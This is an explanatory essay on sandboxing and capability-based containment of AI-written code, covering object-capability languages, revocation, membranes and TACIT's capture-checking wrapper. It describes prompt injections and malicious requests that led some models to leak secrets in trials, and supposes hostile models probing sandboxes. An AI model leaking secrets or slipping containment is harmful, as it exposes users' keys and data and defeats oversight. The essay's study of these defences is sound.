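# Containing AI-written software with capabilities and sandboxes

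## What does it take to run a program safely without understanding it?

Software containment means running a program so that it can affect only a chosen part of the computer. The enclosure is usually called a sandbox. Web browsers have long sandboxed the scripts that arrive with each page, and cloud companies use similar isolation to run many customers' programs on the same machines. A related approach, capability-based security, controls access through the references a program holds. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program without a reference to a file cannot access that file. Both ideas are decades old and were developed to handle code from strangers. AI systems now write much new code, and often nobody reads it closely before it runs.

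By April 2026, AI generated 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI generated more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The share was lower across the industry in October 2025, when Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people in software jobs. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code respondents committed. Only 48% of developers always checked such code before committing it, according to Sonar's overview.

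Code review has not kept up with the code that AI agents write. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding agents, AI systems that program largely on their own. Agents increased the lines of code that firms added by 30% and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review before they join the main code) by 23%. The amount of finished software did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, because reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

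Some teams have eased that bottleneck by having people read less code. The number of changes landing in Anthropic's main repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) calls line-by-line reading at such a pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible". On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automatic classifier now decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by over 40%. That is decent evidence that machine review can replace much human reading without causing more visible failures. But a team undoes only the changes whose faults it notices. When Anthropic tested an automated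 reviewer against the bugs behind past incidents on its own website, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them.

How much code goes unread elsewhere is hard to measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent scrutiny than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

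*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 57.63% and humans alone reviewed 8.08%, though some people surely look without leaving a comment. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those same agents wrote. Only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

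These figures differ, but it seems safe to conclude that a large share of AI-written code goes into use without an independent human reading it. Reading code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. The same was probably true of many large programs long before AI wrote any of them.

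### Why no checker can settle the matter

No tool, however sophisticated, can determine what every program will do by reading its code.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would ever delete a file. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, deletes a file if the answer is "never deletes", and otherwise stops without deleting anything. The checker's answer about this program would be wrong either way. Alan Turing published the original form of this argument, about whether a program ever finishes, in 1936, and Henry Rice extended it in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Strictly, these results concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many for anyone to check them all.

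The theorem allows checkers that err on the side of caution. These are useful, but they also reject a lot of harmless code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that writes text to a file whose location is known only when the program runs. An analysis done in advance has to cover every possible run, so it must assume the program could overwrite any file on the machine. It will reject the program even if every actual write would have gone to the permitted folder. Adam and colleagues therefore add a second check, which intercepts each write just before it happens, when the location is known.

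That second check works without predicting what the program will do. Containment applies this idea as fully as possible. We ask what the program can reach instead of what it will do. The answer depends mostly on which files, connections and devices the host (the trusted system that runs the sandbox) makes available to the guest (the untrusted program inside it). The list of these resources can be two lines long even if the guest has a million lines of code.

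A sandbox doesn't certify the code it runs, so a program can stay within all of the sandbox's limits and still be wrong. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* describes a sandbox as an enforceable contract around a single run, setting out what may enter, what may leave, how many resources the program may use and what an attacker would gain if the isolation failed.

### Three reasons to distrust AI-written code

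The first reason is plain error. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes the key. They found that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Nobody meant any harm, and the user had asked for each step.

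A second reason is that AI systems read material such as web pages, emails and documentation while they work, and text planted in it can steer them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The resulting code serves whoever planted the text, even if neither the user nor the model is at fault.

The model might also write harmful code deliberately, because training has left it pursuing a goal that its users do not share. People disagree a good deal about how likely this is, and one advantage of containment is that nobody has to settle the question before running the program.

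Containment limits a program's reach in the same way whether the threat is a bug, a planted instruction or a hostile model. If the program has no route to the payroll files, none of the three can corrupt them. Adam and colleagues enforce the same policy against a misbehaving model and a model under prompt injection. AI Engineer makes the more general point that "untrusted" describes the assumptions a host applies to a program and is not a judgment of its author, so ordinary buggy software gets the same treatment as malware.

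The three differ in how strong a sandbox they require. A buggy program that tries to open a forbidden file gets an error and usually stops there. Code written to cause harm might probe the sandbox for a flaw, or for a way to signal through it that the designers overlooked. A sandbox that is good enough for mistakes may therefore be inadequate against a capable adversary, so it matters which one its builders had in mind. The design from Adam and colleagues, for instance, guards against tool developers who are "negligent or confused", and treats tampering with the machine that runs the tools as out of scope.

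It also matters who sets the program's limits. If the model that writes a program also lists what the program needs, a mistake or a hostile aim can make the list unsafe, and the sandbox will enforce a bad policy. Adam and colleagues assume that the policy is trustworthy, but note that earlier systems used a language model to generate it. In the example below, a person chooses the limits, which avoids this problem.

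### The sales report

A manager at a small company asks an AI system for a program that turns a folder of sales records into a monthly report, then runs the program without reading it. The same computer holds payroll files and a secret key to the company's cloud account, and it is connected to a network.

On an ordinary desktop system, the program now has nearly all the manager's powers because it runs under the manager's login. This is called ambient authority, meaning power a program has because of who runs it, without anyone having granted it for the task. When one program starts another on Linux, the new one gets its own private memory. But as AI Engineer explains, it normally also keeps the user's identity, along with any open files and connections that the first program did not mark for closing. It also receives a set of text settings, which sometimes contain passwords or keys. Private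 memory stops the two programs from overwriting each other's data, but it doesn't protect the payroll.

The alternative is least authority, the design rule that each component gets only the authority its task needs. The sales program needs only two grants (capabilities that whoever runs a program gives it). One lets it read the sales folder, and the other lets it write a single output file.

| On the machine | With the manager's full powers | With the two grants |
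|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Read, change, delete | Read |
| Report file | Write | Write |
| Payroll files | Read, change, delete | Nothing |
| Secret key | Read, copy, use | Nothing |
| Network | Contact any address the manager could | Nothing |
| Other programs | Start them, with the same powers | Nothing |
| Processor time, memory, disk space | Whatever the system will give | The same, unless the host sets limits |

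The sales report is an easy case because the job is narrow and needs no network. If the manager also wanted foreign sales converted at the day's exchange rate, the program would need a third grant, for network access. Many useful tasks need network access too. Adam and colleagues point out that the right limits depend on context, since publishing a project is often what the user wants but is a disaster when the project contains a key. They expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network, as soon as these get in the way.

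The table also leaves out the program's authority. It lists permissions, meaning what the program may do directly, while authority covers every effect the program can cause, including effects through other programs. Suppose the office mail system emails the report file to the sales team each month. The program has no permission to send email, but it has the authority to put any text in front of a dozen people under the company's name. Anyone can read the permissions off the list of grants, but working out the authority requires knowing what everybody else does with the things the program can access. Much of the theory of object capabilities concerns the difference between permissions and authority. Researchers use graphs of references to trace authority, and they study the "confused deputy", a program that another program induces to misuse its powers.

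Confinement means keeping a program from passing information or authority to anyone except through approved channels. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem. The sales program's only approved channel is the report file. Confinement is stricter than denying access to the payroll, because it also covers data the program reads legitimately, such as the confidential sales records it needs to do its work.

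The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the containment to hold. AI Engineer counts hardware and firmware in it as well as software. Here it would include the processor, the operating system, the sandbox and whatever code sets up the two grants before the program starts. The main gain is that it does not include the sales program. Instead of trusting a new program that nobody has examined, the manager trusts a fixed set of components that many people use and some have studied with care. Those components may be very large, and they have bugs too.

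### Four kinds of harm

A program like this can do four kinds of harm, and each mechanism in the following sections has to deal with all four.

The most familiar risk is leaked data. With the manager's full powers, the program could send the payroll files or the secret key anywhere on the internet. With only the two grants, it cannot read either and has no network access. It could still leak the sales data through the report if the report goes to someone who should not see the detail.

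In this example, containment prevents altered data better than it prevents other kinds of harm. A program run with full powers could delete both the sales folder and the payroll because of one badly written clean-up step. Giving it read-only access to the sales folder and no access to the payroll prevents this, provided the sandbox works. The program can then damage only the report file, though that could mean overwriting last month's report if the manager reuses the file name.

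A program can exhaust the host's resources without accessing anything forbidden. If it gets stuck in a loop, it can occupy the processor indefinitely, and if it writes without stopping, it can fill the disk through the single file it may write to. The two grants limit which things the program may use, but not how much of them, so the host must also limit time, memory and storage.

The last problem is bad output. The program might count refunds as sales and overstate the month's revenue by a tenth, either by mistake or because a person or the model deliberately inflated the figure. It would need only the two grants to do this. Narrowing them further would not help, because the authority needed to write a correct report is also enough to write a false one.

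## How do object-capability languages limit what code can do?

The manager's two grants limit the sales program only if it has no other way to reach a file. Most programming languages provide another way through ambient authority. For example, any line of an ordinary Java program can use the standard library to open a file by name. Object-capability languages remove this ambient authority. They represent each file or network connection as an object, and an ordinary reference to that object is the capability, so there is no separate list of permissions to check.

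### Four ways to gain a reference

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes the object-capability model and illustrates it with a language called E. In this model, a running program is a graph. Each object is a node, made up of code and the references it holds, and each reference is an arrow to another object. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along these arrows, which in practice means calling each other's methods. A few objects are devices, such as a disk or a network connection, that link the graph to the outside world.

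An object can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: some references exist at the moment the analysis begins. The launcher that starts the manager's programs might begin with a reference to the whole disk.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another object receives the only reference to it. If the sales program builds a table of totals, no other object can touch the table until the program shares it.
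- Endowment: an object can give its own references to a new object at the moment of creating it. The launcher gives the sales program its two grants this way.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to both B and C can send B a message containing the reference to C.

Someone has to choose which capabilities a program starts with. Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, describes a system in which each program came with a manifest of the capabilities it needed. The system passed these to the program's main function at the start, and from then on the program handled them as ordinary objects.

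The four rules imply that separate groups of objects stay separate. Suppose a program's objects fall into two groups, S and T, and no object in either group holds a reference to an object in the other. Dropping or rearranging references doesn't connect the groups. If an object in S creates a new object, it can give the new object only references it already holds, which all point into S. We can therefore count the new object as a member of S, and the groups remain unconnected. If an object in S introduces two objects to each other, it must already hold references to both, so both are in S. The same reasoning applies to T. Since no single step can create the first reference between the groups, no sequence of steps can.

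The argument does not depend on what the objects' code does, so it holds for any code. Miller summarizes it as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

However, the separation has to be complete. If an object in S holds even one reference into T, it can send a message that carries references to other members of S, and the groups can then merge. A third object with references to both groups can also connect them by passing a reference from one to the other. The launcher is such an object, because it can reach both the payroll and the sales program. The payroll is safe only if the launcher never passes on its reference to the payroll. But the launcher can be just a few lines long, so a person can read it.

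Miller makes this division of labour precise. Write EA for the authority a program will eventually have, counting every indirect effect. Nobody can compute EA in general, because it depends on what all the code does. TA is the bound we get from the graph alone, if we assume that every object shares everything it can. BA is a tighter bound, which also uses what we know about the behaviour of some of the objects. The three are nested:

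EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If the payroll is missing from TA or BA, it is missing from EA too. TA is easy to calculate but often too loose to be useful. In the sales example, TA includes the payroll because the launcher *could* hand it to the sales program. To calculate BA, we assume the worst about the sales program and read only the code of the launcher and the few other objects that stand between the program and the payroll. Checking only the program's current permissions would be unsafe, because it would miss indirect routes through these objects.

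These rules do not cover plain data. Miller does not treat a reference to a number or a piece of text as a capability, because any program that can work out a number can have it. The secret key to the company's cloud account is such a number. The graph can keep the sales program from reading the file that holds the key, but the program would still have the key if it got the digits some other way. Even then, it could not use the key without a reference to the network.

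### What a language has to remove

The proof assumes that there are only four ways to gain a reference, but ordinary languages provide others. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so code can forge a reference to an object it was never given. Java has static fields, variables that belong to a whole class and that code anywhere in the program may be able to change. Two objects with no path between them can pass references to each other through these fields. Java's reflection library, which lets a program inspect its own objects, can bypass the "private" label that hides an object's contents. Java programs can also call native methods, which are machine code and not bound by any of the language's rules.

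E leaves such features out from the start. Every value in E, even an integer, is an object, and objects interact only by sending messages. An object's private state is stored in the variables of the function that created it, where outside code cannot reach it.

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close define the Joe-E language as a subset of Java, so every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that also passes an extra checker. The checker rejects native methods, requires static fields to hold only data that can never change, and blocks the reflection features that break privacy. Exceptions (the signals a program raises when something goes wrong) must be immutable, because an exception travels up through a chain of callers and could otherwise deliver a capability to a caller that should not have it. Joe-E also forbids code from continuing after a serious error such as running out of memory,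 because the error may have interrupted another object halfway through a change.

JavaScript has a different weakness, because scripts on the same page share built-in objects. One of these objects supplies the methods of every list, and any script can normally replace those methods for all the others. Hardened JavaScript freezes the shared objects before any guest code runs, then runs the guest in a compartment where the only global variables are harmless built-ins and whatever the host adds. Caja and ADsafe, which Mettler and colleagues describe as object-capability subsets of JavaScript, had earlier taken a similar approach to untrusted web content and advertisements.

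Restricting the language itself is easier than restricting its standard library, which has many methods that give code too much access. In Java, for example, a file object has a method that returns the folder containing the file. Code that holds one file could call this method repeatedly until it reached the top folder on the disk, so anything that held a single sales record could reach the manager's payroll. Mettler and colleagues decided which library methods to allow and wrote safe replacements for some of those they dropped. They call this work "taming" and consider it a substantial weakness of their approach, since one wrong decision can undo the guarantee. An earlier security review of a web browser written in E had found that E's own list of allowed methods included several that should have been left out.

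In an example from the same paper, an image viewer accepts plug-ins for new file formats. Each plug-in has a single method that receives an array of bytes and returns an array of pixels. If the plug-in is written in Joe-E and the checker confirms that it is immutable, it cannot open a file, contact the network or remember anything from one image to the next. The worst it can do to the data is return the wrong picture, and users can know this without reading the plug-in's code. Java's types help, because the method's declaration shows that only bytes can go in. Capture checking, a type-system feature that records which capabilities a value can use, takes that idea much further.

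Even a perfect plug-in checker would leave two gaps. First, Joe-E does not limit how much processor time or memory a program uses, and Miller considers full protection against that kind of harm infeasible in E. Second, most existing Java programs would fail the Joe-E checker, and any ordinary Java that runs alongside Joe-E code can break its guarantees. Waterken, a web server that uses Joe-E to host applications that must be protected from one another, has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. The unrestricted code needs as much scrutiny as any other Java.

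### Handing out less than the whole object

A plain reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. Anyone who wants to grant less has to make a second object that does less, and grant a reference to that. This is attenuation. The manager's launcher could do it as follows:

```
function readOnly(folder):
    return object with
        list()     -> folder.list()
        read(name) -> folder.read(name)     # returns text

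start(salesProgram,
      sales:  readOnly(salesFolder),
      report: writeOnly(reportFile))
```

The sales program receives the wrapper and never holds `salesFolder` itself. The wrapper has no method for changing or deleting a record, and the language prevents the program from extracting the original reference from it. No administrator has to approve the wrapper, because anyone who holds a capability can write a weaker version of it. Mettler and colleagues suggest that library authors supply common weaker versions ready-made. For example, a queue could come with a separate object that can only add items to it.

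Suppose the manager also wants the program's access to end once the report is finished. The usual solution is a revocable forwarder, which David Redell described in 1974:

```
function revocable(target):
    live = true
    forwarder = object with
        any message m -> if live: pass m to target
                         else: fail
    revoker = object with
        revoke() -> live = false
    return forwarder, revoker
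```

The launcher gives the program the forwarder and keeps the revoker. The forwarder behaves like the folder while `live` is true and does nothing after the launcher calls `revoke`. If the program has shared its access with a helper, the helper also has only the forwarder, so both lose access at the same time.

The forwarder has a hole, though. Suppose the folder has an `open` method that returns a file object instead of text. The forwarder passes that object straight to the program, which can go on using it after the launcher has revoked the folder. `readOnly` would have the same problem if its `read` method returned a file object that could be written to as well as read. A membrane closes the hole by wrapping every capability that crosses it:

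```
function membrane(target, gate):
    return object with
        any message m(args) ->
            if gate is shut: fail
            result = target.m(wrap each of args)
            return wrap(result)

    where wrap(x) = x                   if x is plain data
                    membrane(x, gate)   otherwise
```

When the program opens a file through the membrane, it gets a wrapped file, and any object it obtains from that file is wrapped too. All the wrappers share one gate, so shutting it cuts off access through all of them at once. Murray explains in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* why the membrane must also wrap what the program sends inwards. Otherwise, an object on the far side could receive a direct reference to the program and use it to pass itself across unwrapped. The membrane does not wrap text, so shutting the gate cannot take back the contents of a sales record the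 program has already read.

### The confused deputy

Even a program that has only the powers its task needs can use one of them for the wrong purpose. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977, when he worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also changed the compiler to record statistics about its use. The statistics file was in the compiler's home directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing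 records.

Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct while the compiler had only the customer's powers, and became wrong when someone elsewhere gave the compiler a licence. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

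Hardy traces the problem to the compiler getting the file's name from the customer but the right to write to it from Tymshare, with the operating system combining the two. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass in another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there. The compiler would not need to check file names because it would never receive any.

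Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates both designs with everyday Unix commands. The copying command `cp a b` receives two file names as text, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat < a > b`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. The result is the same, but `cat` could do the job without access to any other file. The sales program's two grants work like the open files passed to `cat`. If planted text in a sales record suggested a different output file, the program would have no way to open it.

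Removing ambient authority is not enough to stop others from misdirecting a program. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) compare a program to a person with a ring of keys. If the program tries every key on whatever door a stranger names, the stranger can still misdirect it. The protection comes from requiring anyone who names a resource to also supply the right to use it. Even then, a careless program that holds two capabilities can write data to the wrong one.

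### Can capabilities be revoked or confined?

*Capability Myths Demolished* and *Paradigm Regained* reply to two objections that many security researchers for decades considered fatal to capability systems. The objections were that nobody could take a capability back once a program held it, and that nothing could stop the program from passing it on. Paul Karger wrote in 1988 of a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that in systems of unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

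Miller and colleagues answer the objection about revocation with Redell's forwarder. They concede that the critics have a point, since the program keeps its capability for ever. But that capability leads only to the forwarder, which the launcher can disable by calling `revoke`. The program then loses access to the sales folder. The critics had looked only at the program's permissions, which stay the same, and so missed this change in its authority.

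The reply to the criticism about confinement is the rule of introduction, under which a program can pass a capability only to an object it already holds a reference to. A program with no path to an outsider therefore cannot give the outsider anything. Miller and colleagues think the critics pictured capabilities as door keys, which people can copy for anyone they meet. They agree that both criticisms are true of door keys, but argue that nearly all real capability systems work like object references instead.

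In 1984 Earl Boebert made an influential argument that capabilities could break a military rule under which information may flow from a lower security level to a higher one but never back. He argued that a low-level program could leave a capability in storage that a high-level program was allowed to read, and the high-level program could then use it to send secrets down. The argument works if capabilities can travel wherever data can, but in most capability systems they can't, because the system handles the two with separate operations. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way channel in a few lines of E, with one object that only accepts integers and another that only returns them. They also quote Boebert's later description of the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

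Boebert's argument still holds for systems in which a capability is just a secret string of bits, because any channel that carries text can carry the string. The manager's cloud key and many of the access tokens that programs use on the internet are capabilities of this kind.

Confinement also depends on whether a program arrives as code or is already running. Miller and Shapiro imagine a customer who wants to use a calculator program without letting its maker see her figures. If the maker supplies only the code, she can start the program with references she has chosen and know that it has no others. If the calculator is already running, she cannot tell what it is connected to. Code from an AI system usually arrives as text, so whoever runs it can choose its references in the same way. They cannot do this for an online service that the code calls, because the service is already running.

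These replies do not fully answer some of the critics' objections. Dan Wallach and colleagues complained in 1997 that any code that receives a capability "must be trusted to care for it properly". The graph rules weaken that complaint, but a program can still misuse a capability or share it with anyone it can reach. Karger and Herbert wanted a security officer to be able to list everyone with access to a compromised file. Forwarders make such a list incomplete, since the sales program would appear as a user of the forwarder and not of the folder. Miller and Shapiro take this as a reason not to rely on lists of permissions. That seems right, but it is still reasonable for the officer to ask who has access, and answering requires finding and understanding every wrapper between the file and its users.

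*Paradigm Regained* has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It explicitly leaves out covert and side channels, so "confined" there means only that a program cannot leak anything through the messages the model provides for. Several operating-system kernels enforce the same reference rules, and some processors have done so too. Researchers have proved confinement results for one such kernel.

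### When a trusted object hands out too much

The graph rules protect the payroll against whatever the sales program does, but not against mistakes in the wrappers, which are easy to make. *Paradigm Regained* notes in a footnote that the simple forwarder works only if its target never gives clients a direct reference to itself. Stefan and Mitchell make the same point about read-only wrappers in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*. If the folder answers a harmless request with a reference to itself, the program gets full access to the folder, even though the wrapper works as written. A safe wrapper can therefore become unsafe when somebody adds a method to the object behind it.

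A membrane removes that risk but can still fail because of timing. Murray tested several patterns with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a small system can reach. He surrounded each pattern with objects that could do anything the rules allowed, which is a good model of code that nobody has read. He then compared a language that runs one thing at a time with an operating system that runs many processes at once.

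| Pattern | One thing at a time | Many processes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Holds | Holds |
| Revocable membrane | Holds | A message can still get through after revocation |
| Sealer and unsealer | Holds, after Murray ruled out orders of events that real languages forbid | Fails: a program can obtain the sealed capability without the box |

The revocable membrane checks whether its gate is open and then forwards the message. When many processes run at once, access can be revoked between those two steps. A message forwarded after revocation would rarely matter if it only read data for the sales report, but it might if it changed a finished set of accounts.

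The sealer and unsealer fail more seriously. A sealer locks a capability in a box so that an untrusted messenger can carry it. Only someone with both the box and the matching unsealer should be able to get the capability out. The version Murray tested passes the capability through a shared storage slot. This works in a language that completes each call before starting the next, but when many processes are running, the capability can be in the slot at the wrong moment. Murray stresses that the fault is in this implementation and that a safe one may still be possible.

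Stefan and Mitchell repeated the analysis in 2011 with a different tool and found the same faults. They also demonstrated the faults in working E code and published repairs that passed their checks. Mitchell was one of the three critics who had called revocation infeasible ten years earlier. In the 2011 paper, he and Stefan still write that a capability "cannot be simply revoked", but they treat the forwarder as a common way to revoke the access it gives.

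These results are strong evidence about small models of the patterns. Neither study directly modelled the creation of new objects, and Murray's model could not detect faults that arise when a wrapper receives a second call before finishing the first. He cites a real sealer that had a fault of this kind.

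## Can a type checker hold AI-written code to the powers it was given?

Suppose the sales program needs to read a confidential contract and fetch exchange rates over the network, so the manager gives it references to both the contract and the network. No object-capability rule then prevents the program from sending the contract to a stranger. An ordinary sandbox would also allow the leak, since the host has approved each step. To prevent the leak, we need to know whether the part of the program that handles the contract can also use the network.

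Capture checking can establish, before a program runs, that it will use only the powers it was given. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI agents with a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). They work at EPFL, the Swiss university where Odersky created the Scala programming language. An agent connected to TACIT writes a snippet of Scala 3 instead of using its tools directly, and the compiler checks the snippet. If the code passes, TACIT runs it. Otherwise the agent receives the compiler's error message and can try again. Code that passes can affect files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library.

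### Types that list capabilities

An ordinary type describes the shape of a value, such as a number or a piece of text. Capture checking adds a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value might use. In Scala, `Logger^{report}` is the type of a logger that can use the capability `report` and no other. A type with an empty capture set is "pure", and its values hold no capabilities at all. Functions have capture sets too:

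| Type of function | Capabilities it may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | None |
| `String ->{report} Unit` | Only `report` |
| `String => Unit` | Any |

All three take a piece of text, and `Unit` means that they return nothing of interest.

Programmers seldom have to write these sets, because the compiler can usually infer them from the code. If a function's body calls `report.write`, the compiler puts `report` in its set. If the body calls a logger that holds `report`, the compiler treats that as a use of `report` as well. It then compares the function's set with the set that the surrounding code allows. A function that uses only `report` is acceptable where the surrounding code allows `report` and `network`, but not where it requires a pure function:

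{} ⊆ {report} ⊆ {report, network} ⊆ {any}

A capture set is an upper bound, so the compiler sometimes rejects harmless code. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What's in the Box*. When a function returns another function without calling it, the compiler still counts the returned function's capabilities against the function that returns it. The researchers found that this caused no serious trouble when they converted Scala's standard collections library.

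Capture sets can also limit how long a program keeps a capability. In TACIT's library, the function `requestFileSystem` takes a folder and a block of code. It creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block, and revokes it when the block ends. To keep its access, a program might have the block return a function that reads files later. That function's capture set would include the folder's capability. But the type of the block's result can't refer to a capability that exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

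The launcher in the previous section needed a revocable forwarder and a membrane for this. In TACIT, each file object has the folder's capability in its capture set, so the compiler prevents the file object from outliving the block as well. But a program may work out a file's path only as it runs, so the library checks at that moment that the path lies inside the permitted folder.

### A wrapper for secrets

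TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper type called `Classified`. The user marks certain folders as classified, and the library wraps the contents of any file it reads from them. The agent's code has no way to unwrap the text. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The thin arrow means that `op` must be pure. The following snippet, adapted from the library's documentation to the manager's cloud key, passes the check:

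```
requestFileSystem("/company") {
  val key  = readClassified("/company/secrets/cloud-key.txt")
  val tidy = key.map(k => k.trim)
  println(tidy)
}
```

The function `k => k.trim` removes stray spaces from the key. It uses no capabilities, so the compiler gives it the pure type `String -> String`, which `map` accepts. The last line uses the printing capability, but outside `map`, where it has only the wrapped key to print. The agent sees `Classified(****)`, while TACIT sends the real key to the user's terminal through a separate channel.

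Now suppose that planted text has persuaded the model to print the key itself:

```
  key.map(k => println(k))
```

The function inside `map` now needs the printing capability, so its type is `String ->{io} Unit`. The set {io} is not a subset of the empty set, so the compiler rejects the whole snippet before any of it runs. Odersky and colleagues show a snippet of this form from their tests, in which an agent tried to print a GitHub key. In another, the agent tried to write classified text to a file from inside `map`, and the compiler rejected it for the same reason.

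An agent can't summarise a contract it can't see, so TACIT lets the agent's code send wrapped text to a second AI model, which the user trusts and runs locally. The reply is also wrapped, so the agent can save the summary to a classified file without reading it. Text planted in the contract could still distort the summary, but the second model has no tools for sending anything out.

Joe-E can give a similar assurance about a whole plug-in if the plug-in is immutable. Capture checking can give it for a single function, even when the rest of the program can use the network and the disk.

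### Safe mode

These guarantees depend on accurate capture sets, but several features of ordinary Scala can make them wrong. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as another type, which might have a smaller capture set. Reflection, which Joe-E also restricts, lets a program make method calls that the compiler can't check. TACIT compiles all agent code in "safe mode", which forbids unchecked casts, reflection, annotations that switch off checks, and a module of deliberately unsafe operations.

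Safe mode also makes the compiler track changes to variables. Otherwise a function inside `map` could copy the secret into a variable outside it, and other code could print that variable later. In *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026) want the same combination of checks to ensure that the conditions programmers attach to types have no side effects, because capture checking alone doesn't account for all changes to stored data.

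Finally, agent code may use only global objects and functions that are themselves safe. Some useful, harmless library code can't pass the check, such as a cache that stores earlier results in an untracked variable. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe without checking it. This carries the same risk as the "taming" of Java's library for Joe-E.

Exceptions need separate treatment because one raised while code is handling a secret could leak part of it in an error message. Almost any code can raise one, for instance by dividing by zero, and Odersky and colleagues considered it impractical to forbid exceptions. TACIT instead catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values of Scala's standard `Try` type, which it can then wrap like any other value.

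### Does the wrapper stop leaks?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some of which required work on the secret files, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. The simplest injections were instructions hidden in developers' notes, while others imitated system messages or supplied ready-made code for reading the secrets. In another 11 tasks, the user's request was itself malicious. Five asked for secrets outright, and six used a cover story, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model went through the resulting 131 trials in two modes. TACIT wrapped the secrets in one mode and returned them as plain text in the other. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

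| Model | Trials | Secure, secrets wrapped | Secure, secrets in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. MiniMax did especially badly on the malicious tasks, where it leaked secrets in eight cases out of eleven. With the wrapper, the choice of model made no difference to security, as we should expect if the compiler is what prevents leaks.

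We think the typing rule is the main reason to trust the wrapper, and that the trials mostly confirm that TACIT implements the rule properly. Only 22 malicious trials had the wrapper on, and if we treat them as a random sample, zero leaks is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 13%. The 120 injections add less evidence than their number suggests, because Sonnet resisted all of them without help. The attacks that Odersky and colleagues describe try to persuade the model to reveal secrets. A capable adversary might instead look for a bug in the compiler or the library, and the trials didn't test how TACIT would fare against that.

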